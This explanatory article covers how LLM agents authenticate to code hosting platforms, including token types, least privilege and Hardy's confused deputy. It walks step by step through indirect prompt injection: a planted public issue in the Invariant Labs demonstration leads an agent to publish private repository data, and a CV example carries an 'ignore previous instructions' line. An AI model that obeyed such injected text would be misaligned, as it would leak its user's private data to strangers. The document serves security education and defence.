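# Access control and authorisation checks for LLM agents that use code hosting platforms

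## How an agent reaches a repository, and the security ideas involved

A code hosting platform, such as GitHub or GitLab, is a web service where people store software, record every change to it and work on it together. Programmers now hand part of this work to agents. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until the task ends. On a code hosting platform, an action might be reading a file, answering a bug report or proposing a change to the code.

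Many agents have no account of their own on the platform. They use a credential that belongs to a person or an organisation, and the platform treats their requests as coming from that owner. Access control is the set of rules and checks that determine which requests succeed. Most of its ideas come from the era of shared mainframes and apply fairly well to agents, except that a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

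### What the platform holds, and who may write there

The basic unit is the repository, which GitHub's *About repositories* describes as the place for a project's code, its other files and each file's revision history. Everyone on the internet can read a public repository. A private one is open only to its owner, people the owner has shared it with and, if an organisation owns it, certain members of that organisation. The organisation's administrators can always access every repository in it, so a single administrator account may give access to many private projects.

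An issue is an entry in a repository with a title and free text, which people use to report a bug or ask for a feature. A pull request (called a merge request on GitLab) proposes merging changes from one branch, a parallel version of the code, into another. People discuss both in comments. Repositories can also hold workflows, which are scripts that the platform runs automatically when something happens, such as a change to the code or a new issue.

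Changing a repository's code directly requires write access, which owners give to chosen collaborators. Opening an issue requires only read access, according to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, provided the repository has issues switched on. Since everyone can read a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open an issue there and write whatever they like in it. Outsiders can also propose code changes through pull requests. They make a fork (a separate copy of the repository), change the copy and then propose the change to the original, according to the community forum thread *What access permission is needed to create a Pull Request*. Accepting the proposal requires write access, as does editing a workflow. However, an outsider may be able to trigger a workflow, for instance by opening an issue in a repository whose workflow starts on new issues.

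In 2026, GitHub added two settings that limit who can open pull requests and issues. One lets a repository turn pull requests off, or allow only collaborators to create them while other people can still read them and comment (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). The other lets a repository allow only collaborators to open issues (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). An administrator has to choose these restrictions, and a project that wants bug reports from its users has a reason not to. Text from strangers is therefore a normal part of a public repository, and an agent that helps to maintain one will read a lot of it.

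### Ana's two repositories

In the invented example used below, Ana is a developer at a company called Acme and can read and write two of its repositories. The public one, `acme/site`, holds the code for the company's website, and its issue tracker is open to everybody. The private one, `acme/billing`, holds the code that charges customers, and only Ana and a few colleagues can access it.

Ana asks her agent to read each open issue in `acme/site` and label it as a bug report, a feature request or a duplicate of an older issue. The agent runs on her laptop and uses her access token, a secret string that a program presents to the platform in place of a password. Some kinds of token grant much less access than the account they belong to, but Ana's grants her full access to both repositories.

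| Material | What Ana's token allows | What the task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in `acme/site` | Read and write | Read the text, write labels |
| Code and pull requests in `acme/site` | Read and write | At most an occasional look at the code |
| Everything in `acme/billing` | Read and write | Nothing |

Nobody has done anything wrong. Ana needs both repositories for her job, and giving the agent her existing token is the quickest way to get started.

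### The path of one tool call

Agents commonly reach the platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent and passes the agent's calls on to a service. GitHub publishes its own MCP server, which GitHub (2026) describes as a way for agents to manage issues and pull requests, automate workflows, and browse code "across any repository you have access to". According to GitHub (2025), its tools include `issue_read`, `issue_write` and `get_file_contents`, and the default selection covers the groups for repositories, issues, pull requests and users, plus one for information about the current user. Without further configuration, Ana's agent therefore has tools for reading files as well as tools for issues.

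Suppose the agent has reached issue 14. The call goes through these steps, following the message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

1. The agent program has already fetched the list of tools from the MCP server. It places that list in the model's context, the text that the model receives as input, together with Ana's request. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments.
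2. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with particular arguments.
3. The agent program sends the call to the MCP server. In the protocol's vocabulary this program is the host, and the component inside it that talks to one server is a client. Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for security policies and for the user's consent, so the program can stop a call at this point or put it to Ana first.
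4. The MCP server translates the call into a request to the platform's application programming interface (API), the set of addresses through which other programs use the platform. It attaches Ana's token.
5. The platform checks the token and the request, and returns either the issue or an error.
6. The MCP server wraps the issue's text in a result. The agent program adds the result to the model's context, and the model chooses its next call.

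Without some bookkeeping fields, the message in step 3 looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_read",
    "arguments": {
      "method": "get",
      "owner": "acme",
      "repo": "site",
      "issue_number": 14
    }
  }
}
```

The repository appears as ordinary text in it and in the request in step 4. AprovanLabs' *Create an issue*, a copy of GitHub's API description, gives the address for opening an issue as `/repos/{owner}/{repo}/issues`, with the owner and repository filled in by name.

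The bookkeeping fields add little about the purpose of the call. The July 2026 version of the protocol dropped sessions, the lasting connections that tied one message to the next. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), each request now carries the protocol version and the client program's identity and capabilities, none of which describes what Ana asked for. The new version also copies the method and tool name into the web request's headers, where a gateway (a checkpoint on the network between agent and server) can read them without opening the message body. An administrator could therefore allow `issue_read` and block `get_file_contents`. A rule that allows `acme/site` and blocks `acme/billing` would also need the call's arguments, which stay in the body unless the server's developer has marked them for copying too.

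Some agents don't use MCP. An agent that can run commands on Ana's laptop could use `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which sends requests to the platform with whatever credential Ana has stored for it. Steps 3 and 4 then differ, but the platform still receives a request that names a repository and includes one of Ana's credentials.

### Two kinds of check, and two principles

The check in step 5 has two parts, which people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether they are allowed to make it. The platform authenticates Ana by looking up the token and finding that it belongs to her. It then authorises the request after finding that she is allowed to read issues in `acme/site`. If an agent uses Ana's token, the platform authenticates it as Ana.

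The standard source for this vocabulary is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It describes every protected object as sitting behind a wall with one door, where a guard compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. It uses the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants permissions, and which is therefore accountable for their use. In the example, the principal is Ana. The platform's scheme does not include her agent, so the platform may have no way to distinguish a label that Ana set by hand from one that her agent set.

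Two of the eight design principles in the tutorial matter most here. One is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions change.

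The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit damage, because a program that makes a mistake, or that somebody misuses, can do harm only within its permissions. The principle also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to the military rule of need-to-know.

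A system can satisfy one of these principles and fail the other. If the platform checks each of the agent's requests against Ana's permissions, the platform's mediation is complete. The system still violates least privilege, because the token gives access to `acme/billing`, which the agent does not need for sorting issues in `acme/site`. More frequent checking would not help, because the permissions that the platform checks against are wider than the job requires.

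This is easy to overlook because of what security researchers call ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name a resource and an operation, and the system allows the operation based on permissions that the program or its user holds in general. On most operating systems, for example, a text editor can use a file's name to open any file that its user can open. Ana's agent also has ambient authority. If the model writes `billing` where it had written `site`, the agent sends another valid request with the same token, and no one has to grant it new permissions.

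### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes how ambient authority goes wrong. Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. Ordinary users could not write in that directory, so Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", to write there. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the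 compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to files in SYSX, but the code was older than that name, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. A special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

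Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and its licence, but it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and Hardy recalls that the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The term "confused deputy" has since been used for a program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority.

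### Lists and tickets

Hardy's remedy was to have a program present a capability when it asks for a file, instead of just the file's name. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object. Under an access control list, by contrast, each object has a list of the principals who may use it. The program gives the object's name, and the system looks up the requester on the list.

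With capabilities, the compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. The compiler would use the matching ticket to write each output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it, and could not make the compiler write to it just by giving its name. The system would not have to work out whose authority applied, because each ticket would both identify a file and grant access to it.

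Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind an operating system built on capabilities, so he had an interest in reporting that such systems were usually smaller than their rivals and performed excellently. His analysis of the compiler does not depend on that claim.

Code hosting platforms mostly follow the list model. A repository has a list of collaborators, and when a request names the repository, the platform checks whether the requester is on the list. An access token resembles a ticket, since anyone who holds the string can use it. But a token like Ana's covers many repositories, and the request picks one by name, so the separation that troubled Hardy remains. A token valid for a single repository is much closer to a capability. The Model Context Protocol documentation makes the same distinction. A server may give the model an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, to send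 back in later calls. The documentation warns developers that for servers with authentication this identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorisation every time it comes back.

### Instructions inside the data

Hardy could assume that the compiler's programmers had fixed in code which capability to use for each output, and that nothing a user typed could change this. Even a strict capability system would have relied on that rule. An agent has no such fixed rule, because the model chooses the tool and arguments at every step based on the text in its context, much of which comes from people other than the user.

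Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or a bug report, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is indirect because the agent fetches the text while working, and the attacker never types anything into it. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A screening system could carry out the line as a command instead of reading it as part of the document.

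The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison misleads people into expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. Its paper *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* reviews the main defences, which include detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over data, and marking for the model which text is data. The paper argues that they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead.

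That claim is stronger than Hardy's. His compiler was confusable because of how the operating system granted authority, and a better operating system could have fixed that. If the NCSC is right, the model remains partly confusable however carefully the platform grants permissions, so reliable limits have to come from outside the model. In Ana's case, her request to sort the issues enters the same context as the text of every issue a stranger has opened in `acme/site`, and the model chooses its next tool call based on all of it.

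## How the platform decides what a credential may do

The permissions behind an agent's requests limit what an injected instruction can achieve, and on GitHub those permissions depend on the kind of token the agent uses. An agent sorting Ana's issues can also read Acme's billing code with one kind of token, but can do little more than sort the issues with another.

GitHub has two ways of limiting what a token can do. The older one is scopes, which are named permissions that usually cover a lot at once. The newer one is fine-grained permissions, which cover issues, code, pull requests and many other things separately, mostly with a choice between read and write access.

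Some tokens come directly from a person's account, and others come through an app, which is a program registered with GitHub. OAuth is a standard for giving a program access to an account without giving it the password. An OAuth app acts only for people who have authorised it. A GitHub App, the newer type, can also have access of its own. Installing a GitHub App on an account gives it access to repositories there, and authorising it is a separate step that lets it act on behalf of a particular person.

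| Credential | Whose authority | Which repositories | Reading and writing | Lifetime | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | The person who made it | Every repository the person can access | Broad scopes; `repo` allows both | Until someone revokes it, unless the person sets an expiry date | The person |
| Fine-grained personal access token | The person who made it | All or selected repositories of one owner | Separate levels for issues, code and so on | Up to a year, or no expiry | The person |
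| OAuth app token | The person who authorised the app | Every repository the person can access | The same broad scopes | Until someone revokes it | The person |
| GitHub App user token | The person, within the app's limits | Those that both the person and the app can access | Separate levels | 8 hours by default | The person, with a mark for the app |
| GitHub App installation token | The app | Those in the installation, or fewer on request | Separate levels | 1 hour | The app |
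| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The app that GitHub installs to run workflows | The workflow's own repository | Separate levels | Until the job ends, within a maximum | The app |

The lifetimes come mainly from GitHub's list of credential types, and much of the rest comes from its comparison of the two kinds of app. The last column's entries for the two personal tokens are inferred, since GitHub associates those tokens with the person's account.

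### Tokens that stand for a person

Ana's token in the running example is a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes this scope as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code. The scope also covers some organisation resources, such as projects, team memberships and webhooks (automatic messages to other services).

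Every listed scope that allows reading private code also allows changing it, so an agent that only answers questions about a private codebase still needs a token that can modify it. The narrower `public_repo` scope would keep Ana's agent out of `acme/billing`, but only because that repository is private. The agent could still change the code in every public repository that Ana can write to.

An OAuth app token uses the same scopes, but the app holds it. GitHub shows Ana the scopes the app requests, and once she agrees, the app's actions appear on GitHub as hers. Neither type of token has to expire, but GitHub revokes a token if it goes unused for a year or if someone pushes it to a public repository.

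Fine-grained personal tokens fix most of this. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, each one covers the resources of a single user or organisation, and its creator can restrict it to particular repositories. Ana could make one that covers only `acme/site` and allows only reading and writing issues. Acme's administrators could require that they approve the token before it can access anything private. They could also see it and revoke it later, whereas they can't see individual classic tokens and can only block all tokens of that type.

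Some gaps in the fine-grained type affect ordinary agent work. A user cannot use it to contribute to a public repository where they are not a member, work across several organisations at once, or access an organisation's repository as an outside collaborator. GitHub says it is working on these gaps. For now, someone who wants an agent to contribute to other people's open-source projects with a personal token may have to use the classic type, which also covers all their private repositories.

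Every fine-grained token also includes read access to all public repositories. This exposes no secrets, but an agent whose token selects only `acme/billing` can still read text strangers have written elsewhere on the site.

A narrow token limits only the requests that use it. An agent that can run commands on Ana's laptop may find her SSH key, a long-lived credential that programmers use to fetch and upload code. GitHub also links that key to her account, but the token's limits do not apply to it.

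### Tokens that come through an app

A GitHub App user token lets an app act for a user, but GitHub states that the token "only has permissions that both the user and the app have". If the app may write code in a repository and the user may only read it, the token can only read. The same limit applies to which repositories the token can reach. If the app can access repositories A and B, and the user can access B and C, the token works only for B.

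User tokens expire after eight hours by default, but developers can switch expiry off. When expiry is on, the app also gets a refresh token, valid for six months, which it exchanges for new user tokens. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) added an `offline_access` option so that developers who weren't using short-lived tokens could return to them gradually.

The app can also request a user token limited to one repository by giving that repository's ID. GitHub ignores the ID if the app or the user has no access to that repository. A developer who enters the wrong ID may therefore get a token for everything the app and the user can both access, instead of an error.

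An installation token represents the app itself. The app proves its identity with a signed message, and GitHub returns a token that lasts an hour. By default, the token has all the app's permissions in all the repositories of the installation. The app can limit a token to what one task needs by listing up to 500 repositories or a subset of its permissions. GitHub never grants more than the installation has. In October 2026, GitHub finished moving these tokens to a longer format without changing their permissions, repository limits or lifetime (GitHub, 2026).

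The `GITHUB_TOKEN` is an installation token that GitHub creates for each job in a workflow and limits to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's machines and 24 hours on a machine that the customer runs. Despite these limits, an agent can leak whatever that repository contains.

### The rules as set operations

These rules are easier to compare as sets. Treat a permission as a pair of an action and a repository, such as (write issues, `acme/site`). Then define four sets of pairs:

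- **U** contains every pair that the user's own account allows.
- **S** contains every pair that the token's scopes cover.
- **P** contains every pair whose action is among the fine-grained permissions of the token or app.
- **R** contains every pair whose repository someone has selected for the token or the installation.

The symbol ∩ means the pairs that two sets have in common. Leaving aside the reading of public material, which needs no permission, the effective permissions are:

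| Credential | Effective permissions |
|---|---|
| Classic personal token, OAuth app token | U ∩ S |
| Fine-grained personal token | U ∩ P ∩ R |
| GitHub App user token | U ∩ P ∩ R |
| GitHub App installation token | P ∩ R |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | P ∩ R, where R covers only the workflow's repository |

GitHub's documentation supports both app formulas. It lists three conditions for an app acting on a user's behalf: the user must have access to the resource, the app must have the relevant permission, and the account that owns the resource must have installed the app. For an installation token, it lists only the app's permissions and the installation's repositories, so that formula does not include the user's rights, U.

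The same formula determines what a fine-grained personal token and an app's user token may do, but different people choose its terms. Ana picks both the permissions (P) and the repositories (R) for her personal token, subject to Acme's approval. For an app, the developer decides which permissions to request, and whoever installs it at Acme picks the repositories. Ana can decline to authorise the app, but she may have little say over its permissions or repositories.

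An organisation's policies can reduce any of these results further. For example, if Acme has blocked classic tokens, GitHub refuses Ana's requests to Acme's repositories with an error, even if U ∩ S would allow them.

### What Ana's agent can reach

Suppose Acme has a third repository, `acme/payroll`, which is private and closed to Ana. Acme has also built a GitHub App for its agents and installed it on all three repositories. The app has permission to read code and to read and write issues.

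The app's user token gives the agent only the access that Ana and the app share. Ana can access `site` and `billing`, while the app's installation covers `site`, `billing` and `payroll`. Ana may read and write issues, code and pull requests, while the app may read and write issues and read code. The agent can therefore read and write issues and read code in `acme/site` and `acme/billing`.

The table gives the same calculation for each credential. Since everyone can read `acme/site`, its column shows only what the agent could change there.

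| Credential | Changes in `acme/site` | Access to `acme/billing` | Access to `acme/payroll` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token with `repo` | Issues, code, pull requests | Read and write everything | None |
| OAuth app token with `repo` | Issues, code, pull requests | Read and write everything | None |
| Fine-grained personal token for issues in `acme/site` | Issues | None | None |
| App user token | Issues | Read and write issues, read code | None |
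| App installation token | Issues | Read and write issues, read code | Read and write issues, read code |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` in `acme/site`, with permission to write issues | Issues | None | None |

Intersecting the app's rights with Ana's only prevents the agent from exceeding what she could do herself. It keeps the agent out of `acme/payroll`, which she cannot access, but does not restrict the agent's access to `acme/billing`, because she has access to that code.

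If Acme had installed the app on `acme/site` alone, both app tokens would have been limited to that repository, and the user term U would have added no further restriction. U matters more when one app serves a whole company. Such an app has to be installed widely, because each repository will have some employee who wants to use the app on it, and only U then makes one employee's access different from another's.

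With an installation token, the app's developer has to prevent users from exceeding their own rights through the agent. Suppose Ana, who has no access to `acme/payroll`, asks the agent to summarise its open issues. GitHub checks the app's rights, finds them sufficient and returns the issues, which the agent then summarises for Ana. The developer can prevent this by looking up Ana's rights before each call, but GitHub does not require that lookup, and without it the agent is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

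### Two identities in one token

GitHub's two app tokens involve a trade-off between limiting the agent to the user's rights and naming the app as the actor. A user token applies the limit but records the user as the one who acted. A comment appears with the user's picture and a small badge for the app. The organisation's audit log lists the user as the actor, and a separate field shows that the request came through a GitHub App. An installation token attributes the action to the app but doesn't limit the agent to the user's rights. GitHub's example is an issue whose timeline names the app that changed its status.

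GitLab tries to keep both the agent's identity and the user's for Duo, its family of AI features. Agents could already use service accounts, which are accounts for machines, for some tasks. According to GitLab's *Composite Identity for Service Accounts*, such an account did not carry the identity of the user behind the request. An agent using one could therefore exceed the rights of the user directing it, as it could with an installation token.

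GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a single token that combines a service account, which performs the action, with the person who started it. The agent may do only what both the service account and the person are allowed to do, and the token's ordinary scopes limit it further.

The token belongs to the service account, but its list of scopes includes an entry of the form `user:$ID`, where `$ID` is the account number of the person the agent is working for. If Ana's number were 42, her agent's token would contain `user:42`. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a set-up guide for the feature, says that the token refreshes like any other OAuth token.

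Most of GitLab's work went into the authorisation checks. GitLab (2025) redesigned its authorisation system to evaluate several principals at once, and carried the person's identity, along with the service account's, through API requests, automated jobs and background processes. An agent's request may start a job that runs later. If the person's identity were lost before the job ran, only the service account's limits would apply.

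An early version shows how much the intersection can depend on the person's permissions. For Amazon Q, an AI assistant that GitLab offered together with Amazon, GitLab used one service account for a whole GitLab installation. That account had the Developer role on any project where someone called the assistant. The account was the "primary author" of the assistant's actions, and the person who called the assistant was the "secondary author".

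GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, a design proposal, notes that a service account set up for composite identity cannot also work as an ordinary one. This restriction closes an obvious way around the rule. Without it, a program could use the same account without naming a person, and the calculation would no longer include U.

GitLab's composite identity gives an agent roughly the same access as GitHub's user token, but a better record of who did what. Both limit the agent to what the requester is also allowed to do, so Ana's Duo agent could still reach a billing project if both she and the service account could. GitLab's token belongs to the agent's account and also identifies the requester, so a reviewer can see whether Ana or her agent wrote a comment.

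The exception is work that runs on a schedule. No person starts it, so there is no second identity, and only the service account's rights and the token's scopes limit the agent. SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, reports that enabling one of GitLab's agent flows requires the Maintainer role or higher. But that requirement applies at set-up and does not limit each later request to what the maintainer could do.

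### Agents with no signed-in person

GitHub is also extending its support for agents that run without a signed-in person. In late October 2026, it opened a public preview that lets a service authenticate as a GitHub App that an organisation has installed, instead of using an employee's credentials (GitHub, 2026). The preview is for services built with the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building agents on GitHub's AI assistant.

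The developer gives the app the `Copilot Requests` permission, the organisation installs the app, and the service passes an installation token to the SDK. GitHub bills the organisation and applies the organisation's budgets and its rules on allowed models. The organisation's usage reports identify the app in the `app_client_id` field, and an owner can stop the app by suspending or uninstalling it.

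The Copilot permission is for using Copilot, and any access to repositories has to come from the app's other permissions. GitHub's set-up instructions request a token with the Copilot permission alone. Under the rule for installation tokens, that token has none of the app's other permissions, so a service that followed the example would need another token to open a private repository. Keeping the two tokens separate seems sensible, since the part of the service that calls the model then doesn't need a credential that can read code.

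*GitHub Copilot apre agli agenti autonomi*, an article on the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, points out some practical catches. The permission is nominally read-only, yet an app that has it can run up costs. Suspending the app may also stop its other work for the organisation. Developers have to configure the service to use the app's credentials explicitly. Otherwise, the service could fall back on a signed-in user's credentials and lose the separate identity that was the reason for the change.

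Two other changes in 2026 reduce the need for personal tokens. Since July, according to GitHub (2026), the command-line version of Copilot can run in a workflow with the built-in `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so nobody has to create and store a personal token for it. In October, GitHub (2026) made installing apps on an enterprise, the level above organisations, generally available and presented this as a way to replace more of the classic tokens.

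Giving an agent its own identity makes its actions easier to attribute. When an agent works under Ana's name, she is accountable for choices she may never have seen. If the agent has its own name, investigators can search for everything it did, and an administrator can suspend it without locking Ana out. GitHub's app accounts also have no password to steal, unlike the ordinary user accounts that some companies set up for their machines.

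However, an investigator cannot tell from the app's name alone who asked for the action. If forty employees share Acme's agent and it acts with installation tokens, GitHub attributes the action to the agent, and Acme needs its own records to identify the employee. Composite identity avoids this problem for requests that a person started.

Without the user term, the agent's access also no longer changes when people's jobs change. If Ana leaves the billing team and Acme removes her access, U shrinks, and every token that depends on it loses `acme/billing` too. But an installation token keeps its access until an administrator changes the installation. GitHub presents a version of this as an advantage, because an app keeps working after the person who installed it has left. This suits a nightly build, but it also means that nobody's departure will prompt a review of the agent's permissions.

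After a serious breach, GitHub's larger customers can cut off or delete users' credentials in bulk, but this does not affect installation tokens or the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. To stop those, an administrator has to separately suspend or uninstall the app, or switch off workflows.

### What goes into the check

Whatever the credential, the platform's decision about a request comes down to three inputs:

- **Identity** is the account or app behind the token, together with the token's own limits. With GitLab's composite identity, it includes both a service account and a person.
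- **Action** is the operation requested, such as reading an issue or writing a file.
- **Resource** is what the operation applies to, usually a repository or something inside one.

For tokens with scopes, a developer can see part of the comparison in the headers of GitHub's reply to an API request. `X-OAuth-Scopes` lists the scopes the token has, and `X-Accepted-OAuth-Scopes` lists the scopes that the action checks for.

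Ana's agent makes two requests with her classic token, which has the `repo` scope. One reads an issue in `acme/site`, and the other reads a file in `acme/billing`. Both requests are within U ∩ S, so GitHub returns the issue and the file.

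## Why no check asks whether the task needs the data

GitHub correctly allows Ana's agent to read the billing file even if the agent requests it only because a stranger posted an issue with instructions to fetch it. In May 2025, two researchers used a series of such correctly allowed requests to get private information out of a GitHub account, without using a stolen password or a software bug.

### The Invariant Labs demonstration, call by call

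Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, describes an attack on someone who has connected an agent to GitHub's MCP server. The researchers demonstrated it with Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. Their demonstration account owned a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information about the owner.

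To start the attack, the researchers planted an issue in the public repository with instructions to collect information about the owner from the owner's repositories and publish it. Then, acting as the owner, they asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It took information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

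GitHub had to decide on these requests along the way:

| Request | Whose authority | Action and resource | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the planted issue | The attacker's | Create an issue in the public repository | Anyone with an account may do so |
| Fetch the issues | The owner's | Read issues in the public repository | Everyone may read them |
| Fetch private material | The owner's | Read the private repositories | They belong to the owner |
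| Commit the text and open a pull request | The owner's | Write to the public repository | It belongs to the owner |

The attack through the GitHub MCP server uses actions that GitHub has to allow. People need to report bugs in public projects, and owners need to read their private files and change their public ones. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes everything in the attack as working as designed, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack does not use a bug in the server.

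The danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out, which the open-source developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison writes that he had worried about users connecting several MCP servers that together supplied all three, but GitHub's server supplied them by itself.

The demonstration proves that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. Invariant Labs staged it on its own account, does not give a success rate, and sells products that it recommends as a defence. But the same basic pattern worked again in the later GitLost attack, covered in TNW's *‘GitLost’*, where text that an agent read caused it to leak private repositories.

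### What the check leaves out

The platform's decision is a function of the three inputs from the previous section:

`allow(identity, action, resource)`

A check that uses only these inputs can't stop the leak without also stopping legitimate work. Suppose Ana asks her agent on Monday to fix a rounding error in `acme/billing`. On Tuesday, she asks it to label the issues in `acme/site`, and issue 14 contains a stranger's instructions to fetch the billing code and publish it. On both days, the agent requests the same file with the same token.

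| Input | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ana | Ana |
| Action | Read a file | Read a file |
| Resource | `acme/billing` | `acme/billing` |
| Task | Fix a rounding error in billing | Label issues in `acme/site` |
| Author of the instruction | Ana | A stranger |
| Destination of the data | A pull request in `acme/billing` | A pull request in `acme/site` |

The first three rows are identical, so `allow` must give the same answer both times. If it blocks the request on Tuesday, it blocks Monday's work too. To tell the two days apart, a check would need at least some of the remaining inputs:

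`permit(identity, action, resource, task, author, destination)`

The destination is hard to check when the agent reads the file, because the agent may not have chosen it yet. When the agent later opens the pull request, GitHub receives the destination and the text, but no record that the text came from `acme/billing`. A check on the destination therefore has to carry information from the read to the write. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that approving each action separately does not guarantee that the whole sequence is authorised. Some violations arise only from how the actions relate to each other, and a monitor that checks actions locally and never raises a false alarm will miss them.

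*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) turns the missing inputs into a definition. It calls an agent's next action secure if four conditions hold:

- **Task alignment** requires o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Tr, o₀) = 1. The user's objective, o₀, has to be among the sanctioned objectives, O, and the agent's steps so far, Tr, have to serve it.
- **Action alignment** requires Hₐ(a, Tr, o₀) = 1, which means that the next action, a, serves the objective.
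- **Source authorisation** requires, for each source s behind the action's inputs, that s is an authorised source or that Hₐ(a, Tr, o₀) = 1.
- **Data isolation** requires (s, s′) ∈ R for each source s and each recipient s′, where R lists the permitted flows of data.

H_Tr and Hₐ are oracles, which are functions assumed to always return the right answer. On Tuesday, the request for the billing file fails action alignment because the agent does not need the file to label issues. It also fails source authorisation because a stranger prompted it. The pull request would also fail data isolation, unless Acme allows its billing code to be made public.

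The alternative in the source condition covers users who deliberately let outside text direct the agent, for example by asking it to follow a recipe. But because of this alternative, the source condition holds whenever action alignment holds, and the definition already requires action alignment. The source condition can therefore never be the only one to fail, although the paper presents all four conditions as individually necessary. With a perfect oracle for relevance, there would be no need to check who wrote the instruction.

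*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses the same four properties but checks each action against the objective the agent is currently pursuing. An agent that has adopted the stranger's objective passes action alignment, because fetching the billing code serves that objective, but it fails on the source of the command and on the task. This version seems closer to what happens in an injection, and its result depends partly on who wrote the instruction.

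*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes the same gap. It uses "access control" for the standing limits on what an agent may reach, and "authorisation" for what the agent may do for a particular user and task. In those terms, GitHub performs access control on each of the agent's requests, but the authorisation step is missing.

### The check runs, on the user's authority

GitHub checks whether the user has access to the data on every request that reaches it, and in the demonstration the user does have access. Some accounts of the demonstration therefore misidentify the failure. Maple, in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub*, writes that the model "skips the authorization engine", which would have checked the user's access.

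Injected text cannot make Ana's agent skip GitHub's check. Even if the text leads the agent to request files from `acme/payroll`, GitHub refuses because the agent uses Ana's token and she cannot read that repository. The agent can therefore leak only what Ana could leak herself.

Maple is right that the result defeats the purpose of access control, because the attacker gets data that GitHub would never have served to them directly. He is also right that no simple patch fixes it. But the word "skips" suggests a missing check that GitHub could restore. An administrator who believed this might wait for an update or look for failed authorisations in the logs, which would contain only successful requests under the owner's name.

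Whenever Ana's agent acts on a stranger's text, it is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example. The compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and the operating system correctly confirmed this, but the request came from a user who had no such right.

### Why the gap persists

Access checks don't test whether a task needs the data partly because agents use borrowed credentials. GitHub's tokens work as bearer tokens, which *Beyond OAuth* says a service accepts "without any further proof of identity or intent". This was less of a problem before agents, because the person who held the token usually also chose the request. Ana, for example, would not normally open a billing file because of an instruction in a bug report.

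A deeper difficulty is that people set permissions before anyone knows the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An app usually has a fixed purpose, so when the user installs it, its developer can list the permissions it needs, and reviewers can check that list against the code. An agent has no fixed purpose and works out its steps as it goes.

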